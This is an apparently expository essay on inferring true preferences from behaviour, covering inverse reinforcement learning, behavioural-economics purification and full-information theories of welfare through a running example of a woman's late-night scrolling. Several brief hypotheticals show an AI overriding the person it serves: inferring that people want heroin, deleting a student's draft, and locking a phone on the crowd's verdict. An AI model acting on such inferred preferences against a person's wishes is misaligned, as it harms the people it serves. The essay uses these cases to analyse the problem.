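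The degenerate pairs are short because each can be built from the simplest explanation that fits Ana's behaviour, whatever that is. Applying that explanation's planner to its reward function gives her policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the fully rational Ana's reward function is "score 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0", and her planner is "pick the action with the highest score". Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function adds only two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of what Ana wants from its exact opposite.

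Armstrong and Mindermann also tried counting the program's running time as well as its length, but this makes little difference. Another repair is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all of its complexity on one side, but it still allows mixtures of them. For example, Ana might want nothing on weekdays and at weekends want to do exactly what she does. That explanation spreads the complexity over both sides but is no more believable.

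More evidence doesn't help either, because evidence can only favour one explanation over another if they predict different things. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, compares the problem to choosing between general relativity and a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two, but physicists needn't care, since they could use either theory to calculate an orbit. The choice does matter for preferences, because an AI that pursues one version of what people want will act very differently from an AI that pursues another. In an example from a commenter on the post, an AI might infer that people want heroin, since anyone who tried it would act as if they wanted it, and that they are making a mistake by avoiding it now.

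### How much of this is proved

The proof that any goal fits any behaviour is trivial and complete, and the regret bound is also a theorem, but the simplicity results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the few extra instructions are short. There is no accepted general definition of a reasonable language, and the length of the same explanation can differ between two languages by any amount. The condition still seems mild, because picking the highest score from a list takes a line or two in the languages programmers use.

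The claim that the sensible explanation of someone's behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, supported by several arguments. A full account of someone's mistakes has to give the size of each bias in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes.

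These arguments make it plausible that our judgements about rationality are complicated. They are less convincing as evidence that the sensible explanation contains much that isn't already in the behaviour. The size of Ana's biases shows in what she does, so any explanation of her behaviour has to reproduce it. If her brain passes wants through something like a planner, the sensible explanation could be one of the most compact descriptions of her behaviour. But it would then be only about as simple as the degenerate pairs, to within a few instructions, and its reversed twin would be just as simple, so the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture.

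The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient* (2018) and published its referees' comments on a draft. One referee complained that the regret result was not new, and that the simplicity argument rested on a strong assumption and a constant that might be very large. But the referee still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after the authors replied. Another pointed out that the paper included no experiments with people, and that existing methods perform well enough even though they don't guarantee the true reward.

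That last point holds for some uses. A developer who only wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can use any reward function that leads to good driving, whether or not it matches the driver's motives. Google Maps also deals with choices that people mostly make well. The point is less reassuring for Ana, because the question is whether she chooses well at eleven o'clock.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

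Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. They see their result as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. One such assumption might be that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This would exclude the perverse Ana and probably the Ana who wants green walls.

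Ana can't settle the question by telling the assistant what she wants, because speaking is also behaviour. The policy already includes her saying at breakfast that she wishes she had gone to bed, and under the reversed explanation she always says the opposite of what she wants. Treating her remark as an honest report is therefore a normative assumption. It's a very natural assumption, and an assistant would be foolish to do without it, but the record of her behaviour doesn't establish it.

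*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) has a related proof for systems that learn about a person from a personal archive. If two possible people would leave identical archives but want different things, any method that uses only the archive will be wrong about at least one of them half the time or more, however long the archive is. Reliable statements of preference can tell the two apart, and so can interventions or a justified restriction on what the person might be like. For Ana, offering her a free hour at six is an intervention that would tell apart many realistic explanations of her late nights. It wouldn't tell apart the five in the table if each planner is extended in the same way, because they would all predict the same response.

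Someone who thinks preferences are states of mind might suggest looking inside a person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this idea using a poker example. Alice has a strong hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. These opposite goals would lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it looked at the cards or at Bob. But this works only if a variable named "probability of winning" actually represents that probability, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain. Armstrong has since tried to build an account of preferences from such internal evidence, stating his assumptions explicitly.

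### Putting the bias in by hand

In practice, researchers know a good deal about how people go wrong and can write it into the algorithm. Evans and colleagues did this in early work for two kinds of error, false beliefs and temptation. Their simulated person walks around a grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. She divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient she is, so the donuts become more tempting as she gets close. A "naive" walker sets off for the cafe but gives in when she passes a donut shop, while a "sophisticated" one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

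In one test the walker made three trips, ending up with donuts twice and at the cafe once. An algorithm that allowed only for random noise inferred that she preferred donuts. One that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. The main clue is that she took the long way round to the cafe, which makes little sense unless she was trying to avoid the donuts. Ana would give a similar clue if she sometimes left her phone in the kitchen at ten. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split and is at best weak evidence that the algorithm agrees with human judgement.

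A bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer, if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever rewards lie near it, so an observer can't tell from her path which reward she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference from her path.

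Inferring what someone wants from their behaviour depends on assuming the right bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite several late nights. An algorithm that treated temptation as the only bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine designed to help could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

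### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having a neural network learn the planner. Because of the impossibility result, they added two assumptions. The first was that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. The second was that either people are close to rational or the researchers know what they want in some of the tasks. They tested the idea on 12 kinds of simulated agents, including short-sighted, overconfident and time-inconsistent ones, which moved around 14-by-14 grids. The researchers had written the agents' rewards themselves, so they could check the answers. They scored each method by how much of the available reward an ideal planner would earn if it pursued the inferred goal.

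| Assumption about the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network introduced some error. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the two learning methods recovered about 87%.

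The last row shows that the method that learned almost nothing about the rewards was the best at predicting behaviour. For the time-inconsistent agent that doesn't foresee its own lapses, which is the one most like Ana, it predicted 71% of moves in new grids. The version that started from a rational planner recovered far more of the reward but predicted only 62%. A developer who judged these methods by how well they predict behaviour would therefore have chosen the one that learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. The experiment is old and used no real people, but it shows that what the theorem describes can happen in training.

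Recent work loosens some of the assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the requirement that people behave the same way throughout, so an algorithm can learn from someone who is still finding out what works. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about people's ratings of AI answers, adjusts the rationality parameter β for each response, to give less weight to biased responses without discounting people who avoided the bias in the same situation. Both methods still rely on substantial assumptions about how people turn wants into actions.

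### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the planner distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that this depends on the kind of error. A wrong noise level does no harm, for the reason shown in the example of Ana's 80%. A wrong discount rate, the factor by which someone marks down a reward for each step of delay, can do a lot of harm however small the error is. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action in the same order. If the discount rate is off by any amount, no standard method can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which point the two functions are almost unrelated.

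Suppose Ana multiplies rewards one step away by 0.9, but the algorithm assumes she uses 0.91. The algorithm might add to her reward function a gain of 910 for going to bed and a loss of 1,000 one step later. At 0.91 these cancel exactly, so the algorithm can't rule them out from her behaviour. At her real rate the loss counts for only 900, leaving a net gain of 10, which is more than everything else at stake between sleep and scrolling.

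This is a strange worst case. A developer could rule out reward functions with huge gains and losses that happen to cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions of this kind, but warn that they must not exclude the true reward function. Such a restriction seems safe enough for bedtimes, but it is one more assumption that didn't come from watching Ana.

Even a perfect model of a bias may not be enough to correct it. Suppose the assistant knows that Ana halves the value of whatever comes later, and has worked out that at eleven she prefers scrolling to sleep by exactly 1 unit. This would be true if scrolling is worth 4 and rest is worth 6, because she counts the rest as only 3, and in that case she would be better off asleep. It would also be true if scrolling is worth 1 and rest is worth nothing, in which case she would be better off on her phone.

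A choice at noon would distinguish these two cases, because Ana would set a lock for the evening only if she values rest. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a similar problem generally remains for people whose plans change as temptations get closer. In almost any environment, some other reward function would produce the same behaviour but imply different choices once the inconsistency is removed. Unlimited data doesn't change this. To work out what Ana would do without the pull of the phone, an assistant will usually need evidence or assumptions about her rewards as well as her biases.

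### Borrowing people's assumptions

People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time. A friend who hears about Ana's evenings won't think that she hates rest and is bad at avoiding it. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which would explain why their judgements of each other often agree.

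Large language models might supply these assumptions, since they train on an enormous amount of writing about what people want and why they fail to get it. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), for example, a language model generates a list of things someone might want and predicts what a person who wanted each one would do. The system then works backwards from what the person did to what they probably wanted. The tests used simple stories in which someone walks towards one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed.

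Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared language models with people on two tasks. The first was to predict which of two gambles people would choose, in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice that pays most on average, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The second was to infer what someone likes from what they picked, in 47 cases, and GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with people's. The two results are consistent because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. The model had apparently learned how people interpret each other, including the main error they make.

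Those models are now several generations old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, and often more rational answers in tasks about beliefs. This finding concerns the models' own choices, not how they interpret other people's. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or did surprisingly badly. Stronger models have since replaced these. Still, a developer has more reason to ask a language model what Ana probably wants than to ask what it would choose in her place.

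Language models don't refute the theorem, even though they learned all this from text and writing is a kind of behaviour. They learned to predict what people would say about Ana, which doesn't establish whether those people would be right. The developer decides to rely on their judgement, as Evans and colleagues did when they used human guesses to check their algorithm. This is often a good decision, and there may be no better one available. But most people who heard about Ana might say that she lacks willpower, when eleven o'clock is the only time she has to herself, and an assistant that had learned to agree with them would lock her phone.

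## True preferences as choices with the mistakes removed

Many behavioural economists make a normative assumption that would give Ana's assistant more to go on. They assume that people have preferences worth satisfying, that errors distort some of their choices, and that an analyst who understands the errors can correct for them. What remains after the correction is the person's purified preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the approach famous with *Nudge*, their 2008 book on steering people towards better choices without forbidding anything. They wanted to make people better off "as judged by themselves". By their standard, a decision is bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. (Philosophers have their own theories of what someone would want after full reflection.)

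Correcting people's errors sounds less bossy than ordinary paternalism. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) contrasts such correction with a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants the chocolate, and the parent overrules that wish for the sake of a balanced diet. An economist who purifies Ana's preferences, however, claims to be carrying out her own judgement.

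In some cases this claim is hard to dispute. Households often buy energy on a complicated tariff when another supplier would sell them the same product for less. Infante and colleagues accept that these choices are mistakes, since everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. But we can rank tariffs by price regardless of what anyone thinks of them, and we have no comparable measure for ranking sleep against scrolling.

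### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to get as far as possible without guessing what lies behind people's choices. They describe a choice situation by the set X of available options and the conditions d in which the person chooses, such as the time, the order of the options or which one is the default. These "ancillary conditions" may affect what she does, but the analyst doesn't count them as part of what she gets. Their rule is:

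x ranks above y if she never chooses y in any situation (X, d) where x is also available

Suppose Ana can sleep, scroll or answer work email after midnight. On some days she decides at noon, by setting her phone in advance, and on others she decides at midnight.

| When she chooses | Options | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Sleep, scrolling, work email | Sleep |
| Midnight | Sleep, scrolling, work email | Scrolling |

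She never picks work email, so sleep and scrolling both rank above it. Neither sleep nor scrolling ranks above the other, because she picks sleep at noon and scrolling at midnight. An assistant that followed the rule would keep work email away from her at night but have no basis for deciding whether to lock her phone.

The rule is strict, since a single contrary choice removes a ranking, but it never produces a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, and someone offered Ana all three. Whichever she picked, the option ranked above it would also be available, and the rule ranks one option above another only if she never picks the lower one when both are available. An assistant that used the ranking therefore could not be turned into a money pump, however erratic Ana's choices were.

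The rule also never ranks an option above the one Ana picked if both were available to her in a situation that counts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other ranking with this property leaves more pairs of options unranked than theirs does.

The conflict in Ana's choices would disappear if "scrolling, chosen at midnight" and "scrolling, chosen at noon" counted as different options. Bernheim and Rangel count a feature as part of an option only if it would stay the same when someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. "Chosen by Ana at midnight" stops being true when the assistant chooses for her, so it isn't part of the option. If it were, her own choices would give the assistant no guidance. Hunger passes the test because it changes what eating is like. Whether Ana has already had an hour to herself that day seems to pass for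 the same reason. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will sometimes disagree about which features count.

The assistant has to set some of Ana's choices aside before it can rank sleep and scrolling. Sleep ranks higher if it leaves out her midnight choices, and lower if it leaves out her noon choices. Bernheim and Rangel describe an argument for each approach. One is that choices made in advance avoid the lapses of self-control that temptation brings. The other is that people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", they write. The assistant would need other evidence, such as what Ana knows or what state she is in when she chooses.

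### What makes a choice a mistake

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reviews several criteria economists have proposed for setting choices aside. The most widely used is that the person misunderstood the facts, as Ana does if she scrolls after misreading the clock. Bernheim proposed a stricter version in 2016, which Thoma (2020) describes in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. It counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the facts and would have chosen differently had she understood them. Under this version, Ana's scrolling is not a mistake if she would have scrolled anyway knowing the correct time.

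Another criterion counts a choice as a mistake if the person made it in conditions that impair understanding. Ana is always tired at midnight, so the assistant could use this criterion to discard everything she does at that hour. But it would then also have to discard her choices to put the phone down.

A third sign of trouble is a reversal, in which someone makes opposite choices between the same options, but a reversal doesn't show which choice to drop. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money had a median valuation of $3.12 for the mug. Other students, who were given the mug first and could then sell it back, had a median valuation of $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things. It is hard to see how owning a mug for a few minutes could be a good reason to value it twice as much, but this doesn't show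 that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

The clearest evidence of a mistake is a dominated choice, where another option is better in some way that matters to the person and worse in none. The expensive energy tariff is an example, but Ana's scrolling isn't, because she enjoys it more than lying in the dark.

Bernheim and colleagues prefer to call a choice "improvable" rather than a mistake. They mean that a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and perfect calculation would choose differently. Someone who books the first decent hotel she finds may not be making a mistake, since a longer search would take her an evening, but a planner who could search instantly might find her a better one.

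A person's choice can be improvable because she misunderstands her options, fails to find the best one, or has the wrong goals. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could ever prove that a person has the wrong goals. Suppose someone claims that people drink too much soda because they give too little weight to their health. Evidence might show that soda drinkers have false beliefs about the risks, or that they care about their health but don't think about it when they buy a drink. But these are both failures of understanding, not wrong goals. If a drinker knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it, no further fact will show that she is wrong. The same is true of Ana if she knows exactly how she will feel in the morning.

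Bernheim and colleagues tested three ways of detecting improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people. A typical task offered $14 for sure or a 50% chance of $30, which pays $15 on average. In other tasks the sure amount was a dollar above the gamble's average payout, so people who cared only about the average would have taken the sure amount half the time. In the main experiment, participants took it 74% of the time. Economists disagree about whether this much caution over small sums is a taste or an error.

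The first method was to check whether people understood the task. Before choosing, they filled in a table with the odds and payments for each option, and 11% of the tables contained errors. People took the sure amount in 75% of the tasks where they had filled in the table correctly and 67% of the others, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their caution. But the researchers also set tasks without any risk, in which "50% of $30" meant $15 and only one answer was right. The table check missed a substantial share of the wrong answers in these tasks, so it may have missed errors in the risky ones too.

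The other two methods are newer and meant to catch more kinds of error, but they gave opposite results. One treats low confidence in a choice as a sign that the person could have chosen better, and by this standard the people who weren't cautious were making errors. The other looks for the same pattern of choices in the tasks without risk, where it would plainly be wrong, and it identified the caution as the error. Further tests cast doubt on both methods. People often reported low confidence because they didn't know whether they would be lucky, or because they liked both options about equally. The matching pattern in the tasks without risk came largely from people who thought those tasks were risky, and it shrank sharply among people who understood them.

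Checking what people understand therefore remains the best of the three methods, even though it misses a lot. Bernheim and colleagues argue that wrongly discarding a good choice is worse than failing to discard a bad one, because an analyst can always add another test. This gives Ana's assistant a reason to set aside her midnight choices only when she is wrong about something that matters to her. If she just says she isn't sure she wants to keep scrolling, she may mean it's a close call.

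### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Even if better methods one day detect every error of reasoning, Infante and colleagues doubt that removing the errors would leave a consistent set of preferences. They argue that economists who purify preferences in this way treat a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has stable and complete preferences, and the shell distorts them through inattention, poor memory and weak will. Nobody has explained how the inner agent arrives at its preferences. Behavioural economics began with the discovery that human thinking often fails to produce consistent choices, so it is odd for behavioural economists to assume that people have consistent preferences underneath.

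Infante and colleagues base their main example on Thaler and Sunstein's well-known cafeteria. A man called Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. The director wants to arrange the food to suit Joe's true preference. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, she should ask what Joe would choose if he had perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Infante and colleagues call this improved Joe SuperReasoner. He is otherwise the same as Joe, including in how he feels.

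SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could instantly calculate which to choose if there were a formula for weighing health against enjoyment, but nobody has shown that there is one. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it. So his choices can also depend on how the counter is arranged, and then the director can't use them to decide where to put the cake.

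Requiring a perfectly rational person to always have a settled preference would force SuperReasoner to pick one, arbitrarily if necessary, and stick to it. But an arbitrary preference that an imaginary person adopts to be consistent is hardly one Joe had all along.

Infante and colleagues find the same problem in one of the more rigorous methods of purification, which Han Bleichrodt and two co-authors proposed in 2001. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical medical gambles. The patient's answers are inconsistent. He may, for instance, have treated the step from a 99% chance to certainty as much bigger than the step from 10% to 11%. The doctor fits a model that includes such distortions, sets them to zero and chooses the treatment that the corrected model favours. This treats the patient as someone who got the probabilities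 wrong. But the survey stated the probabilities, and a patient who had just read "1%" could presumably have repeated it correctly. So his answers don't show that he held false beliefs about the probabilities, even though he chose as if he did.

Infante and colleagues don't object to the doctor's calculation itself. She has to decide somehow, and making the answers consistent may be a sensible way to do it. They call this regularisation and compare it to a study of unemployment in which researchers have to assign one home address to everybody, including people with two homes or none. The researchers need the addresses for their model, but they don't claim to have discovered where those people really live. An assistant could tidy up Ana's choices in the same way, as long as it didn't present the result as what she had wanted all along.

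### Joe in front of the mirror

Daniel Hausman, who defines preferences as total evaluations, also defends purifying them, though he thinks preferences are evidence of what is good for people, not what makes it good for them. He replied that purification needs no inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These are ordinary facts about a real person, and they show that health and appearance matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets. An economist can conclude from them that Joe would rather have the fruit, without assuming that an agent inside him weighs the options.

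Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) responded in *‘On the Econ within’* by adding details to the story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. In the cafeteria he weighs these concerns differently, and would regret not having brought enough money for the cake. Hausman's conclusion follows only if Joe's judgement at the mirror takes precedence over his judgement in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which judgement is closer to his true self may not settle the matter, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

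Ana, too, might regret either choice. At breakfast she wishes she had gone to bed, and at midnight, holding a locked phone, she might wish she had never set the lock. How much this supports Infante and colleagues depends on how consistent a person's regrets are. If Ana regretted her late nights at most times of day, usually including midnight, Hausman's inference would be reasonable, and demanding a theory of correct reasoning first would be pedantic. But if her regrets depend on her surroundings as much as Joe's do, we can't tell from them which choice was the mistake.

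### Consistency without an inner agent

Defenders of purification can also drop the claim that purified preferences already exist inside the person. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, finds it more plausible to treat them as the preferences a person should have, given her own desires, and would have if she were rational. One way to make this exact is to imagine a version of Ana whose beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, and who otherwise differs from the real Ana as little as possible. The real Ana's purified preferences are whatever this imagined Ana prefers. It doesn't matter how the imagined Ana came to have them, so psychologists don't need to find a hidden faculty that produces them.

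Suppose Ana intends to be rested tomorrow, believes she has to go to bed now to manage it, and knows this is up to her, but intends to keep scrolling. These attitudes don't fit together. She could fix this by intending to sleep instead of scroll, and the assistant should then help her get to bed. She could also fix it by giving up the intention to be rested. Each fix changes one intention, but the two lead to opposite advice.

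A defender might answer that Ana's wish to be rested supports her plans for work and for the people around her, so giving it up would create new conflicts. That may well be true of Ana. Where it isn't, the defender can break the tie with general knowledge, such as that sleep is good for people. This is easier to accept for someone who, like Hausman, treats preferences as evidence of welfare, since other evidence can then count too.

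Thoma argues that relying on such general knowledge changes what the economist is measuring. Purification was attractive because it deferred to the person's own view, but here the economist's view about health decides the answer. She thinks this already happens in discussions of nudging, where writers tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier snack. The precision fallacy of her title is to reason that because people ought to have precise, consistent preferences, there must be a precise fact about which ones would serve them best. For example, someone looking for a flat may care about its size, the commute and being close to nature, without knowing exactly how to trade these off. Even if rationality requires her to settle on a consistent ranking of flats, several rankings would fit her desires equally well. An economist who picks one for her before she has settled on it is adding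 precision that her desires don't have.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, reach a similar conclusion by listing the assumptions that economists use to infer welfare from choices. Two of these assumptions compete. One is consumer sovereignty, which gives authority to people's own choices. The other is that the preferences that matter for welfare don't vary with context, even if choices do. Purification needs the second, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that little justifies it when people's behaviour varies with context. For instance, if Ana wants one thing at noon and another at midnight, her choices give no reason to think that a single preference lies behind both.

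Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call this an impossibility result, but they conclude only that it might be impossible to find a general method for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices. Some methods could still work in particular cases, such as the energy tariffs.

### Widening people's opportunities

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, proposes that economists stop trying to work out which options people truly prefer. Under his opportunity criterion, people are better off whenever they keep every option they had and gain at least one more. He thinks economists should address their advice to citizens, who can each see what a wider choice offers them, rather than to a planner who arranges things for their benefit. Citizens may know that their choices depend on context and still want others to respect those choices.

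By this standard, Ana gains from a lock she can switch on and off whenever she likes. A lock she can't undo is harder to judge, because it gives her an extra option at noon by taking one away at midnight.

In her 2020 paper, Thoma agrees that Sugden's criticism defeats any method that depends on a complete hidden ranking, but argues that economists can still rank options using Bernheim and Rangel's rule. In her view, people start with desires about particular features of their options, such as rest, fun or time alone, and often form an overall preference only when they have to choose. If someone picks one option over another in every context, the chosen option very probably serves those desires better. If her choices vary even though she has understood everything, her desires may be too imprecise to favour either option. The rule then leaves the two unranked, which accurately describes what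 she wants.

This weakens Sugden's case for his criterion but doesn't show that the criterion is wrong. Thoma's own approach lets an economist correct people about the means to their goals, but never about the goals themselves. She admits that anyone who defers to people about their goals, even when those people may be wrong about what is good for them, needs a reason not to defer to them about means as well.

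Sugden's criterion is also limited in practice because it compares only sets of options. The cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, but the criterion can't help her choose what, since every arrangement offers the same food. Ana's assistant has the same problem at midnight if it controls what appears when she picks up the phone. Bernheim and Rangel's rule wouldn't help the assistant choose between sleep and scrolling either, although it would keep the work email off the screen.

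## True preferences as what a person would want after full reflection

Many philosophers would say Ana's assistant should start from what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant to the decision and had thought it through. On this view, these idealised preferences are her true preferences. Finding them takes more than correcting her errors of reasoning, because new facts and experiences may change the desires she reasons from.

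### From Harsanyi to Railton

The economist John Harsanyi separated a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Manifest preferences show in her behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. True preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were "in a state of mind most conducive to rational choice" (Harsanyi 1982, quoted in Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). The man who reached for the wine with cyanide in it had a manifest preference for that glass but a true preference for the water. Harsanyi later called the two kinds "actual" and "informed" preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He also wanted to exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as those based on envy or malice. This is a separate moral judgement,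 because a person who knew all the facts could still be envious.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt described how information is supposed to change a person's desires. She brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they can affect what she wants, and without anyone praising or scolding her. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. For example, someone who grew up poor might hoard far more money than she can use. If she pictured her bank balance clearly each time she felt the urge to save, the urge might fade. If it didn't, Brandt would count it as rational, even if her friends found it odd.

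The philosopher Peter Railton added a further step. In Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, the example is a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full information, unlimited powers of imagination and no lapses in reasoning about means and ends, can see that he needs clear fluids. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers arrived at Railton's definition. Slightly simplified, the successive versions are:

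- X is good for Ana if she wants X.
- X is good for Ana if she would want X with full information.
- X is good for Ana if a fully informed Ana would want the actual Ana to want X.

The last version, Railton's, needs its extra step because becoming fully informed changes what a person has use for. A fully informed Ana never loses track of time, so she wouldn't want a reminder at half past ten. The actual Ana does lose track, and her informed self could see that a reminder would help her. In Railton's own example, someone who already knows everything doesn't want to learn more, but might well want her ignorant self to. Shemmer imagines a labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem is weak evidence of what would be good for the actual labourer, who can't follow the question.

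Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and what is available to drink. In Railton's view, the wishes of an imaginary person don't make anything good, but Lonnie-Plus would form his wishes in response to those facts, so his wishes indicate where Lonnie's interests lie.

### Being wrong without being overruled

People can be mistaken about what they want. The idealised view can explain this without relying on somebody else's idea of a good life, which is hard to do. Lonnie is wrong to want milk because he himself would want something else if he understood his condition, regardless of any doctor's values. Railton adds that if Lonnie became convinced of this, he would probably count it against drinking the milk, even if he still craved it.

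This account also protects unpopular tastes from outsiders' judgement. If a fully informed Ana would want the actual Ana to scroll until one, then scrolling is good for her, even if her doctor disagrees. Railton accepts that some people may be "put together" so that they need rather unappetising things to flourish. He would call cruel ends immoral but wouldn't deny that they could be good for the person who has them.

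David Enoch, another philosopher, doubts that anyone who grounds a person's good in her desires is entitled to improve those desires first. It makes sense to change the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to repair. Similarly, if Ana's desires make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to correct them. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealise desires only to get answers that already seem right to them.

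Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the facts that matter are those about the person's options. Someone who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two of them would be miserable together, wants a marriage she can't have. If a person would still want something once she understood it accurately, her desire is more truly a desire for that thing. This seems to me the best reason for idealising, and it fits the ordinary remark that someone didn't "really" want what she got. But it supports idealising only until a person understands her options, which doesn't require her to know everything.

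### Every experience in one mind

Sobel himself had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the full-information version was unworkable. To compare the lives open to her, Ana's informed self has to know what each would be like from the inside, but some experiences rule out others. She can't learn what each of her possible first kisses would be like by trying them in turn, because after the first one she is no longer someone who has never kissed anybody.

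An obvious fix is to have her forget each life before she tries the next, then give her back all the memories at the end. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post in which the writer Gwern outlines Sobel's argument, points out that her judgements at different times may disagree, so there has to be a way to decide which of them counts.

Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one doesn't change who you are. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathy for others, or one of resolute obtuseness, you have to be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference.

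Norlin answers that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the advisor must never make a mistake. People compare meals, jobs and holidays from imperfect memory every day, and an advisor who did this much better would still be worth hearing. This argument is convincing for Ana's bedtime, which doesn't depend on exactly how every life she might lead would feel. It is less convincing for a choice that would change what she cares about. A judgement can be slightly wrong only if there is a right one, and there may not be one if Rosati's chameleon has no view of its own.

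### Advice from a stranger

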